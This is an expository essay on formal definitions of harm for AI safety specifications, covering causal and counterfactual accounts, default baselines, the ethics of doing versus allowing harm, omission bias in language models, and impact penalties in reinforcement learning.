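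The arithmetic is correct, and Richens and colleagues accept it. They reply that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be harmless or morally preferable. The harm is 0 because the action is being compared with itself, just as any drug has an average effect of zero when compared with the same drug. Asking whether the medication injured the patient means comparing it with no medication, and on that comparison the allergic reaction was a harm. In the two-treatment model, a patient who dies of the allergy to treatment 2 would have survived untreated with a probability of 0.5, so the harm is 0.5 even if the guidelines recommended the treatment.

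I think measuring harm against a default action works well for inquiries after the fact, when investigators know what happened and can choose the comparison that fits their question.

 

The objection still partly applies to safety specifications, because they have to name the default in advance. If the default is to follow the clinical guideline, a controller that always does so satisfies the specification by definition, however many patients this injures.

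Choosing no treatment as the default has a different drawback. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *Quantifying Harm* that a hospital that treats nobody then harms nobody, and so ranks above one that gives treatment 2. This ranking holds under any specification that only limits harm. The harm-penalised utility also counts benefit. Under it, no treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so no treatment ranks higher only if λ is above 3. In the dose study, though, Richens and colleagues thought a λ of 100 appropriate for medicine.

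Beckers and colleagues prefer to compare each action with all the alternatives at once. On their analysis, treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die on it and would have survived on treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms 20%, because their broader notion of causation also counts patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 is still less harmful than treatment 2, but it is no longer harmless.

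An engineer might try to close both gaps by requiring that no patient end up worse off than under either default (no treatment, or a guideline that recommends treatment 2). None of the three options in this example would meet that requirement. Treatment 2 leaves 10 patients in 100 worse off, because they would have survived untreated. Giving nothing leaves 40 worse off, because treatment 2 would have saved them. Treatment 1 leaves 16 worse off, although it harms nobody by the original formula.

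## Harm measured against a default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues change the counterfactual comparative account in two ways. They add a default utility, the level of welfare a person could normally expect, and count an event as harmful only if the person ends up below it. They also use a different test of causation, because asking whether the person would have been better off without the event gives wrong answers in cases of preemption, where a second cause would have produced the same outcome if the first had not.

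### Why the but-for test fails

A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) repeats a well-known counterexample. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause, although she plainly broke the bottle.

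Autonomous systems could face the same situation. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp, mistaking it for a rebel camp. Rebels next door were about to kill the refugees. Every refugee would have died either way, so the drone did them no harm according to the but-for test.

Halpern and Pearl published their first definition of actual causation (what caused what in a particular case) in 2001. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. The definition allows us to imagine that Billy did not throw, in which case the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. But imagining that Suzy did not throw would make Billy a cause too, so the definition needs an extra clause to exclude him. Halpern and Pearl updated the definition in 2005 in response to counterexamples, and more counterexamples followed.

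Halpern's modified version of 2015 is simpler. We change the event being tested, and we can hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually took. Billy did throw, so we can't suppose that he didn't. But his rock never hit the bottle, and we can hold that fact fixed while removing Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw was a cause.

Beckers and colleagues use a version that names the alternatives. X = x rather than x′ is an actual cause of outcome o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

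- AC1: x and o both actually happened.
- AC2: there is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that freezing them at their actual values and changing X to x′ gives o′ instead of o.
- AC3: X contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too.

When the frozen set is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) treats A as a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B given some appropriate fact.

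### Batman's heart attack

Bradley's example of preemption is a Batman who drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body, and it would have killed him had he still been alive. In the model that Beckers and colleagues use, each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. H stands for the heart attack, C for the cannonball hitting him, S for death from the heart attack, K for death from the cannonball, and D for death from any cause:

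S = H

K = C and not S

D = S or K

| Course of events | H | C | S | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No heart attack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, K frozen at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No cannonball | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The but-for test fails because Batman also dies without the heart attack, as the second row shows. In the third row, K keeps its actual value and he lives, so AC2 holds and the heart attack caused his death. The cannonball is not a cause, because the heart attack still kills him when the cannonball is removed, whichever variables are held fixed.

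This answer depends on S and K being in the model. If a modeller leaves them out and writes D = H or C, removing the heart attack while C stays at 1 still leaves Batman dead, and there is no other variable to hold fixed. Neither event is then a cause by itself, only the two together, as in overdetermination cases in court. A world model that records whether people die, but not what they die of, is too coarse for the modified definition to identify the heart attack as the cause.

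Nobody has shown that this definition of causation is correct. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is correct, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions the most influential account but says that a universal definition has been elusive. Beckers, who developed the harm definition with two co-authors, has since proposed a different account of causation in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025). According to the three co-authors, most of the harm analysis would still hold under a different definition of causation, but some verdicts could change.

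### Conditions H1 to H3

To get from causation to harm, Beckers and colleagues add an outcome variable to the causal model, a welfare level W between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default level d. An event X = x with outcome o harms a person if there is an alternative x′ for which both of these hold:

- H1: W(o) < d, so the person ends below the default.
- H2: X = x rather than x′ causes o rather than some better outcome o′.

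The event strictly harms the person if a third condition also holds:

- H3: W(o) ≤ W(o″), where o″ is what would really have followed x′, with nothing frozen.

Batman's heart attack meets all three conditions if the default is being alive. He is dead, the heart attack caused his death, and he would have been equally well off without it.

H1 alone would be a fixed threshold, with the faults described earlier. H2 removes one of those faults, because the reservoir controller in the drought had no better option and so did no harm. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a disease for which surgery can bring only temporary relief. The patient stays below the default of good health, but it would be wrong to say that a successful operation harmed them. H1 excludes cases in which somebody merely fails to give a person something extra, such as a set of golf clubs.

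The infusion patient from the first section ended at 0.5, and would have had 0.3 with no drug and 0.7 with the nurse's treatment. If the controller can only give its usual dose or nothing, H2 fails, so there is no harm under any default. If it could also have given the nurse's treatment, there is harm when the default is 0.6, the patient's level on arrival, but not when it is the hospital's 0.4.

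### The car and the fence

A self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead and is on course to hit it within 8 seconds, but its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over after an alert. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, which leaves him with a welfare of 0.5. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely, for a welfare of 0, and with no collision he would have been unhurt, with a welfare of 1.

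The manufacturer has programmed only two options for such cases: drive into the fence (F = 1) or do not intervene (F = 0). Let P be the presence of the stationary car, FH hitting the fence and CH hitting the stationary car:

F = P

FH = F

CH = P and not FH

In the actual run, P, F and FH are 1 and CH is 0. Changing F to 0 without holding any other variable fixed makes CH = 1, and Bob's welfare falls to 0. Changing F to 0 while holding CH at its actual value of 0 leaves him unhurt. So driving into the fence rather than not intervening caused Bob to be injured rather than unhurt. With a default welfare of 1, H1 and H2 hold, so the car harmed Bob. H3 fails because his welfare would have been 0 if the car had not intervened. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

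That verdict rests on an odd comparison, with an outcome in which the car neither steers away nor hits the vehicle in front. Neither of the car's two options could have produced that outcome. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, whose examples the paper discusses, deny that there is any harm in a case with essentially the same structure.

Richens and colleagues describe two more cases with the same equations. In the first, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which prevents a more effective thief from taking both. In the second, she shoots Bob dead because a torturer is about to kill him slowly and she cannot stop it any other way. They think Alice harms Bob in the first case but, on the most natural reading, not in the second. Under conditions H1 to H3, both cases count as "harm but not strict harm".

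### Who lists the options

Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. The model represents this option as a third value, F = 2. If he is right about his driving, an alert would have left him with a welfare of 1 without freezing any variables. All three conditions would then hold, and the car would have strictly harmed him.

The crash and the injury are the same in both accounts. The two sides differ over whether Bob could have reacted in time and whether an action counts as an option if the manufacturer chose not to program it. Beckers and colleagues say they intend their analysis to locate the disagreement, not settle it. They make the same point with Veronica, who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her from a river. The rescue does no harm if the only alternative is to let the woman drown, but it can count as harm, depending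 on the default, if the model also includes a rescue that leaves her arm intact.

Because the definition requires only one suitable alternative, adding options to the list can change "no harm" to "harm" but never the reverse. A manufacturer that wants to prove there is no strict harm therefore has a reason to keep the list short, since a proof that is valid for the listed options could fail if one more were added.

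A very long list causes a different problem. A system that can write software, send messages and move money nearly always has some option that would have left a given person better off. H2 is then almost always satisfied, so in practice whether there was harm depends on H1, and the definition becomes a threshold again.

### The version in the guaranteed safe AI paper

In their appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, adopt this definition with H1, H2 and a default utility, but without H3. They also simplify the definition of causation, so that A rather than A′ causes B rather than B′ if B′ would have happened had A′ happened instead. They write that the real definition is "somewhat more complicated" but that this form suffices for their purposes. The simplified form holds no variables fixed, so it is the but-for test.

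Under the simplified form, neither the heart attack nor the cannonball harms Batman, because either would have killed him without the other. This holds even though his death leaves him below any sensible default. The simplified form also implies that the drone that bombed the refugees did not harm them.

This could happen in a hospital with two infusion pumps connected to one patient. Suppose a fault makes the first pump deliver a lethal dose, and the second would have delivered the same dose if the first had not. The first pump passes the simplified test because the patient would have died anyway, and the second passes because it did nothing. Separate proofs for the two pumps would therefore miss the harm. A verifier that treats both pumps as one system would find it by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if both were switched off.

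The simplification also removes the difference between harm and strict harm, because H2 now compares the outcome with what would really have happened. The intermediate verdict of harm without strict harm, which the manufacturer had to justify, is therefore no longer possible. The list of options matters as much as before, since the car did Bob no harm when it had two options but did harm him once the alert was added.

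*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), another AI safety paper, makes a similar simplification. It uses the work of Beckers and colleagues as its example of a causal account of harm, but its own formula takes a baseline decision that led to a good outcome and computes what another decision would have led to in the same case, again without freezing any variables.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the default utility as the "expected or 'normal' utility" in a scenario and treat it as given along with the model. They call the definition of harm a starting point and say that implementing it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

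### What the full definition costs to compute

The but-for test takes much less computation than applying AC2 in full, which may require trying every set of variables that could be frozen. A model with 30 such variables has more than a billion sets. The modified definition is easier to compute than the two before it, which Halpern counts as an advantage, but deciding causation under it is still DP-complete. Problems in the class DP combine two searches, in this case one to find a set to freeze that makes AC2 true and one to check that no smaller part of the event would do. Computer scientists expect the hardest problems of this kind to take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

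The 2022 paper points out that deciding harm must be at least as hard. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues prove that it is exactly as hard, with or without H3. They do not expect this to matter much in practice, because the models people need will usually be small or have symmetries that shorten the search. They add that but-for causation often suffices, in which case the time depends only on the number of alternative actions.

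Richens and colleagues disagree. Even their simple dose study has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, which nobody can enumerate, and they say most machine learning problems are worse. Their objection is strongest for verification, because the results about DP concern one case in which every fact is known, whereas a verifier has to rule out harm in every case the world model allows.

### From whether to how much

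Beckers and colleagues later extended the definition to amounts. If X = x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max{0, min(d, W(o′)) − W(o)},

and the harm of the event is the largest such value over all alternatives. The default acts as a cap. If the infusion controller could have given the nurse's treatment and the default is 0.6, the harm is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The missed improvement from 0.6 to 0.7 does not count. With the nurse's treatment as a default action, the formula by Richens and colleagues gave 0.2.

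Averaging this harm over uncertain outcomes can lead to recommendations that most people reject. Beckers and colleagues consider a driverless car that can travel at the speed limit, with a one in a million chance of a fatal crash, or at 80% of the limit, with half that chance. Arriving on time has a utility of 1, arriving late 0.9, and dying −1,000,000. If the default is 1, the slower car causes a harm of 0.1 on almost every trip because it arrives late. The faster car causes an expected harm of about 0.5, because on one trip in two million it kills somebody who would have survived in the slower car. Minimising expected harm therefore favours the slower car, but most people would rather buy the faster one.

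To match that preference, the paper replaces each probability with a weight, which can be 0 for very small probabilities. The fatal crashes are then left out of the sum, and the faster car counts as less harmful. This may describe drivers accurately, but it would be alarming in a safety specification, because a verifier could certify the car without counting the deaths. Beckers and colleagues note that people also overweight small risks, as many Americans did when they drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001, and that policymakers will have to decide how far to follow such habits.

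### No recipe for the default

The discussion so far has assumed that d is known. Beckers and colleagues say that many factors can go into a good default and that they "do not give a general recipe" for choosing one. They regard this flexibility as a strength. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending their life may agree on all the facts, and the definition lets them express the dispute as a disagreement about d. The same flexibility lets a missing tip count as harm in the United States but not in much of Europe.

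A medical example in *Quantifying Harm* shows how the choice of default can change a decision. A medicine keeps a patient stable at a welfare of 0.5. Surgery would cure the patient completely or, with a small probability, kill them. Suppose that probability is 10%. If the default is full health, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.45 for the medicine, which forgoes a cure in nine cases out of ten, and 0.05 for surgery. (The paper's own figures differ slightly, but the ranking is the same.) If the patient has lived with the medicine for years and 0.5 seems the appropriate default, the medicine's expected harm falls to 0 and surgery's stays at 0.05. A system that minimises expected harm would therefore choose surgery under the first default and the medicine under the second.

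Leaving the default d unspecified may well be a strength for a court or an ethicist, but an engineer has to supply a number, or a rule that produces one for every situation the system might meet, before the verifier can run.

### Objections from Richens and colleagues

Richens and colleagues argue that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary but not sufficient for harm, and that the definition therefore classifies some harmless actions as harmful. One of their objections is to the search over all alternatives, which makes treatment 1 count as harmful in the two-treatment example. That verdict might be fair for a doctor who could tell in advance which treatment would work for each patient, but ordinary doctors cannot, and drug trials do not compare a medicine with the best treatment for each individual in hindsight.

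A second complaint is that H1 can fail to count a harm that someone else has offset. Bob has $1. Alice steals $100 through his credit card, and Eve gives him $100 out of pity. He ends with $1, which is all he could expect, so H1 is not met and the theft does not count as harming him. To count it as a harm of $100, the default would have to be at least $101, more than Bob has ever had. The default would also have to rise with the amount stolen, although it is supposed to be independent of Alice's actions.

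Their most damaging example involves a drowning soldier. His officer could swim out to him, but two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. On the but-for test, the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way. The full definition, however, counts the officer's decision as a harm. It allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, and a rescue would then have succeeded. H3 does not rule out this verdict, because the soldier would also have died if the officer had actually attempted a rescue. The default does not rule it out either, because any default high enough to make the fatal shot a harm also applies to the officer's decision.

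The soldier's case has almost the same causal pattern as Batman's. In both, removing the first event triggers a second cause of death, and holding that second cause at its actual value saves the victim. It will therefore be hard for a test that uses only the equations and the welfare levels to count the heart attack as a harm but not the officer's action.

Richens and colleagues get both answers by letting the analyst choose which causal paths to count. The analyst ignores the first event's effect on the second killer in a preemption case, but includes it in the soldier's case. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst extra freedom to tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers who measure treatment effects along particular paths routinely make the same choice. But those researchers choose paths for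 a particular study, whereas a specification would need a rule for choosing them in cases nobody has seen yet.

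## Harm by failing to act

The two definitions disagree about whether the officer did harm by doing nothing and leaving the soldier in the river. With an inaction baseline, an idle system's harm is always 0, however badly the person fares, because the system matches the baseline exactly. An infusion controller that never delivers the drug therefore satisfies the inaction property for every patient, including those whom its usual dose would have saved.

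Philosophers disagree about whether allowing harm is morally different from doing it. Anyone who writes an inaction baseline into a specification sides with those who think it is, and takes a more extreme position than most of them do.

### The case for a difference

Philippa Foot compared a judge with a trolley driver. The judge can frame and kill an innocent man or let a riot kill five people. The driver can stay on a track where the trolley will kill five or steer onto one where it will kill one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Foot thought the judge must not kill the one but the driver may. The judge chooses between killing one and letting five die, whereas the driver will kill somebody either way.

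Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence, or keep it going when it would have stopped. They allow harm if they remove an obstacle to the sequence or fail to stop it. This differs from the distinction between moving and keeping still, since an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled. Foot thought doing harm was harder to justify than allowing it because rights against interference are usually stronger than rights to help.

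Warren Quinn tried to explain why rights against being harmed should be stronger than rights to be helped. Suppose a man is trapped on a road and others would gain by driving over him. Quinn argued that if they may do so whenever their gain exceeds his loss, the man has no real say over his own body. Quinn also counted some failures to act as doing harm. In one example, a train passenger sees someone tied to the track and could stop the train, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn held that the passenger kills that person, because he is using the train's motion for his own purpose. By the same reasoning, an AI system that leaves a machine running because the machine serves its goal could do harm without issuing a command.

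Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had shown only that some rights must take priority, not that rights against interference should. Fiona Woollard answers that our bodies and belongings are truly ours only if others may not intrude on them and we need not always put them at others' disposal. The first condition requires a constraint against doing harm, and the second requires a permission to allow it. In her analysis, if Bob pushes a boulder that crushes Victor, an unbroken chain of events runs from Bob to something that belongs to Victor. If Bob fails to stop a falling boulder, his behaviour is a background condition and not part of the chain. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her book, argues that this analysis misses some clear cases of doing harm.

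### The case against

James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Quinn replied that two wrongs can be equally bad even if one of them is easier to justify. The police need less of a reason to enter a home without permission than an ordinary citizen does, but an unjustified police break-in is no better than a burglary. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, also rejected the inference, because a factor could matter in some settings and not in others, so one matched pair cannot show that it never matters.

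Kagan challenged the distinction between doing and allowing harm by asking what it consists of. One proposal is that we merely allow a harm if it would have happened had we never existed. Kagan imagined a prince who squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses and the prince starves. Had the king never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the proposal implies that the king killed him, when the king plainly only let him die.

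Jonathan Bennett proposed distinguishing doing harm from allowing it by counting the ways a person could have behaved. The person did the harm if most of those ways would have avoided it, and allowed it if most would have led to it anyway. It is hard to see why that count should matter morally, and most readers conclude that on Bennett's account doing harm is no worse in itself than allowing it. The count also gives odd results. Suppose any movement by Henry will trigger a motion detector and blow Bill up. If Henry waves an arm, then on Bennett's account he merely allows Bill's death, because nearly everything he could have done would have killed Bill.

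### What an inaction baseline adds

Alan Donagan's version of the distinction between doing and allowing harm uses a test nearly identical to an inaction baseline. He asked what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. If the harm would have occurred anyway, the agent allowed it.

An inaction baseline classifies some cases in ways many people would reject. In an example of Jeff McMahan's, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give 10% of the man's income to save people in a poor village. He phones to stop the payment. McMahan thinks the man merely allows the villagers to die, but under an inaction baseline the phone call harms them, because they would have lived if he had not called.

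The baseline also gives no weight to harms that the system allows. Foot, Quinn and Woollard claim only that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. They can still condemn a parent who lets a child starve, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites failing to feed one's children as an obvious example of an appalling way to let someone die.

The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues is less extreme. With inaction as the default, withholding a unit of benefit lowers the system's score by 1 and doing a unit of harm lowers it by 1 + λ, so λ sets how much worse it is to do harm than to allow it. At the λ of 100 that they used for medicine, a system in the judge's position would kill the innocent man only if this saved more than 101 others. A system driving the trolley would stay on course and kill the five unless λ were below 4. Foot thought the driver was permitted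 to turn, because staying on course is also killing. The formula cannot count those five deaths as harm done by the driver, since staying on course is the default.

The verdict can also depend on when the inaction begins. Suppose someone puts poison in a teapot in the morning and could still warn the victim in the afternoon. Keeping quiet completes a killing if measured from the morning, but is harmless if measured from the afternoon, because the victim dies if the poisoner does nothing from then on. Nathan Hanna argues for a verdict between these two. The poisoner must warn the victim even if this means leaving five strangers to drown, which suggests that silence is worse than ordinary letting die. But the poisoner may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea, so silence is not as bad as killing.

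### Golf clubs and tips

Any comparative definition must distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. In the standard example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that Batman harmed him, which almost nobody accepts.

Beckers and colleagues compare this with a second case, in which Batman thinks about tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The two cases have the same causal structure. One variable represents whether Batman hands something over, and another, which represents whether the other person gets it, always equals the first. If welfare is 1 with the clubs or the tip and 0 without, the equations and welfare levels are the same in both cases, yet many Americans would say that Batman harmed the waiter.

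A default action and a default utility both supply the missing information:

| Batman gives nothing to | Default action | Default utility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend who has no claim to clubs | Keep the clubs | 0 | 0 |
| A caddy who gets new clubs every season | Give the clubs | 1 | 1 |
| A waiter in the United States | Tip | 1 | 1 |
| A waiter where nobody expects a tip | Keep the money | 0 | 0 |

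With the default action, the harm is 0 whenever Batman does what the default prescribes. With the default utility, causation holds in every row, so harm depends on whether the other person ends up with less than they could expect. The two methods agree in all four rows only because whoever set the defaults had already decided what Batman owed. The default also depends on duty in medicine. In the earlier example, a doctor who neglected to give treatment 1 did an expected harm of 0.6. For a passing stranger with no duty of care, Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default, so the harm is 0 even though the patient still dies.

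A default utility and a default action can give different results when a third person is involved. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Suppose Bob's welfare is 0.3 after the robbery, 0.5 if nobody robs him, and 0.6 if he also has the clubs. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be above 0.3. With a default of 0.5, Eve's robbery does a harm of 0.2. Alice's decision does the same amount of harm, because giving Bob the clubs would have raised his welfare from 0.3 to above the default. Beckers and colleagues let the default vary with the context, but Alice and Eve act in the same context. A default action avoids counting Alice's decision as harm, since the analyst can choose a separate default for each person, with Alice keeping her clubs and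 Eve robbing nobody.

### A machine that is already in control

"Doing nothing" is much harder to define for a system that is already controlling something than in the cases so far. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss penalties that discourage an AI system from changing its surroundings. Most of these penalties compare the world with what it would be if the system took a "null" action that does nothing. They point out that a null action may be safe for a cleaning robot, but a car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Restarting the comparison at every step makes the problem worse, because the car is already moving each time. Starting the comparison from the moment the system took control does not help if it took over from a human driver at speed.

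A crash is a bad baseline for two reasons. If the specification penalises any departure from the baseline, it penalises the car for staying on the road. If it counts only outcomes worse than the baseline as harm, almost nothing the car does to its passenger qualifies. In the earlier example, Bob's car could steer into the fence or not intervene. If not intervening is the baseline, hitting the stationary car doesn't count as harming Bob, and neither does any manoeuvre that injures him less.

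The infusion controller raises the same difficulty. Suppose the controller has been giving the drug for hours and the patient has come to depend on it. The controller then halves the rate, and the patient ends at 0.4.

| Meaning of "doing nothing" | Patient would have ended at | Verdict on halving the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the pump | 0.2 | Benefit of 0.2 |
| Never have connected the pump | 0.3 | Benefit of 0.1 |
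| Leave the rate as it is | 0.5 | Harm of 0.1 |
| Sound an alarm and hand over to the nurse | 0.7 | Harm of 0.3 |

"Never have connected the pump" is ambiguous. Lindner and colleagues note that a system's mere presence can change its surroundings, so a world without the system may differ from one in which it sits idle. If the hospital stopped employing a night nurse when it bought the controller, then without the controller a nurse would have been there and the patient would have ended at 0.7. Kagan's king affects his brother in the same way, since the brother starves only because somebody else holds the throne.

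Engineers can replace the null action with a fallback that experts consider safe. Beckers and colleagues describe a standard for self-driving cars under which the car alerts the driver, waits 10 seconds, and then flashes its lights, slows down and eventually stops. This is a sensible default, but the car is still acting, since it has to control its speed and direction until it stops. Lindner and colleagues say that designing such a fallback takes time and is not always feasible, and they regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

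Even where the null action is safe, comparison with it can discourage useful action. In an environment very sensitive to small disturbances, almost any action leads to a very different future from inaction. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a system will then do nothing unless its penalty is small, in which case it may cause real damage. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill make a similar argument about people. They argue that everything we do will eventually harm someone in ways we cannot foresee, so if doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, we should do as little as possible. Our actions are just as likely to have unforeseen benefits, but Mogensen and MacAskill reply that doing good has no special moral weight to set against doing harm (reported in Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*).

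Unruh's answer is that doing harm is harder to justify only if the action raises somebody's risk of harm as judged beforehand. A specification could adopt this rule, but on a natural reading Treatment 2 from the earlier example would then pass, because it cuts every patient's risk of death from 50% to 20%. Yet of every 100 patients, it kills 10 who would have survived untreated.

### Writing a duty to act as a deadline

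An engineer who wants inaction to count as a failure can also require action directly. Liveness properties, a class of properties in formal methods, look suited to this. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined a liveness property in *Defining Liveness* (1985) as one that every finite run can still go on to satisfy, whereas a violation of a safety property is final. "The controller eventually gives the drug" is a liveness property because, however long the controller has waited, it may still give the drug at the next step.

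Liveness is a poor way to express a duty because it sets no deadline. If a patient's blood pressure collapses at noon and the controller delivers the drug at midnight, after the patient has died, the run still satisfies the property that the drug is eventually delivered. No monitor could report a breach, since the controller could always deliver the drug later.

A deadline solves both problems. Under the rule "within 60 seconds of a collapse in pressure, give the drug or sound the alarm", a violation is final once 60 seconds have passed without either. The rule is therefore a safety property, and verifiers can check it with their usual methods if the model includes a clock. The only remaining liveness requirement is that the clock keeps running, because in a run where time stops at the 59th second, the controller can avoid missing its deadline without doing either.

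An idle machine satisfies any list of banned actions but violates this rule, and the verifier can detect the violation without a hypothetical run. As with the list of banned pathogens, somebody made the comparison in advance when choosing the trigger, the response and the 60 seconds, perhaps by asking what a competent nurse would do. Duties can also conflict with bans. If the patient has already had the maximum dose, the controller cannot give more of the drug without exceeding the limit. Allowing it to sound the alarm instead removes that conflict, but the alarm helps the patient only if somebody comes.

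Deadlines for acting work for emergencies that engineers can list. But a general-purpose AI system could help someone at almost any moment, so it would constantly violate a duty to prevent every preventable harm. Its specification would have to state whom it must help and when, much as tort law generally imposes a duty to rescue only within particular relationships.

### How language models treat omissions

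If developers let a language model judge what counts as harm instead of defining it with a formula, the model's treatment of omissions will come from its training. In psychology, omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions. *CogBias* (2026) distinguishes it from status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested for omission bias using two versions of each dilemma, in which doing nothing led to opposite outcomes. According to *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), that study used 13 such pairs and found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people.

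Lee and colleagues built a larger test with 218 pairs. In one, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend could kill it to end its suffering. In one version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether the driver will tell them to go ahead. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether the driver will stop them. If a model answers "no" both times, the deer suffers in one version and dies in the other, but the driver does nothing in either. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. A model biased only toward the present state, with the deer alive, would answer "no" and then "yes", which counts as consistent.

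Among the eight models in the main test, the share of pairs with two "no" answers averaged 30%, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. In three model families, the larger version showed less of the bias than the smaller one. Five other models had shares between 6% and 25%, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. All of these models predate the strongest ones of autumn 2026.

The 30% overstates how common the bias is across moral dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which AI personas representing five moral theories disagreed, and the mean was about 17% in a random sample from the full pool of 657 pairs. In the test, inaction always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" to any question would look biased towards inaction. This worry is realistic because *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg,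 2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. The questions also ask what someone will do, not whether doing nothing would be harmful, so the results are only indirect evidence about any notion of harm the models have learned.

Asking the models to reason step by step cut mean omission bias from 30% to 14%. But the share of pairs with two "yes" answers, where the model intervenes whatever the outcome, rose from 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the same situation with the default reversed raised omission bias to 57%, although one might expect this to expose the inconsistency.

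*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that correcting this kind of bias requires choosing how to fix it. A developer could train a model to answer the two deer questions consistently, but would have to decide whether the consistent answer is to kill the deer or to let it live, and the test provides no basis for that choice.

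## Interference, offsetting and delayed effects in impact measures

Some researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, have tried to limit side effects by including the comparison with doing nothing in the reward. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined side effects in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP as effects on the environment that are unnecessary for the system's objective. For example, a robot told to cross a room causes a side effect if it breaks a vase that it could have walked around.

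A designer cannot list in advance everything a system should not damage, so an impact measure penalises change in general. It subtracts from the reward a quantity that grows with the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline. The main proposals date from 2018 to 2020, and researchers tested them in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. These tests are still useful because they show how a system behaves when a given baseline shapes its reward, and some of that behaviour is hard to foresee from the definitions.

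### Baseline, distance and weight

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into parts that a designer can choose separately. When the system takes action a_t in state s_t and the world moves to s_{t+1}, it receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between the actual state and the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a cooking robot will still break eggs, because the reward for an omelette outweighs the penalty. It will not break a vase to save a few steps.

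The baseline state s′_t can be any of the following:

- Starting state: s′_t = s_0, the world as it was when the system was switched on.
- Inaction: s′_t = s_t^(0), the world at step t if the system had done nothing since the start.
- Stepwise inaction: s′_t = s_t^(t−1), the world at step t if the system had done everything it did except its latest action.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and points out that each baseline assumes something about how the world came to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people had already arranged things as they want them. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way would have arranged them that way. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep readjusting to whatever the system does.

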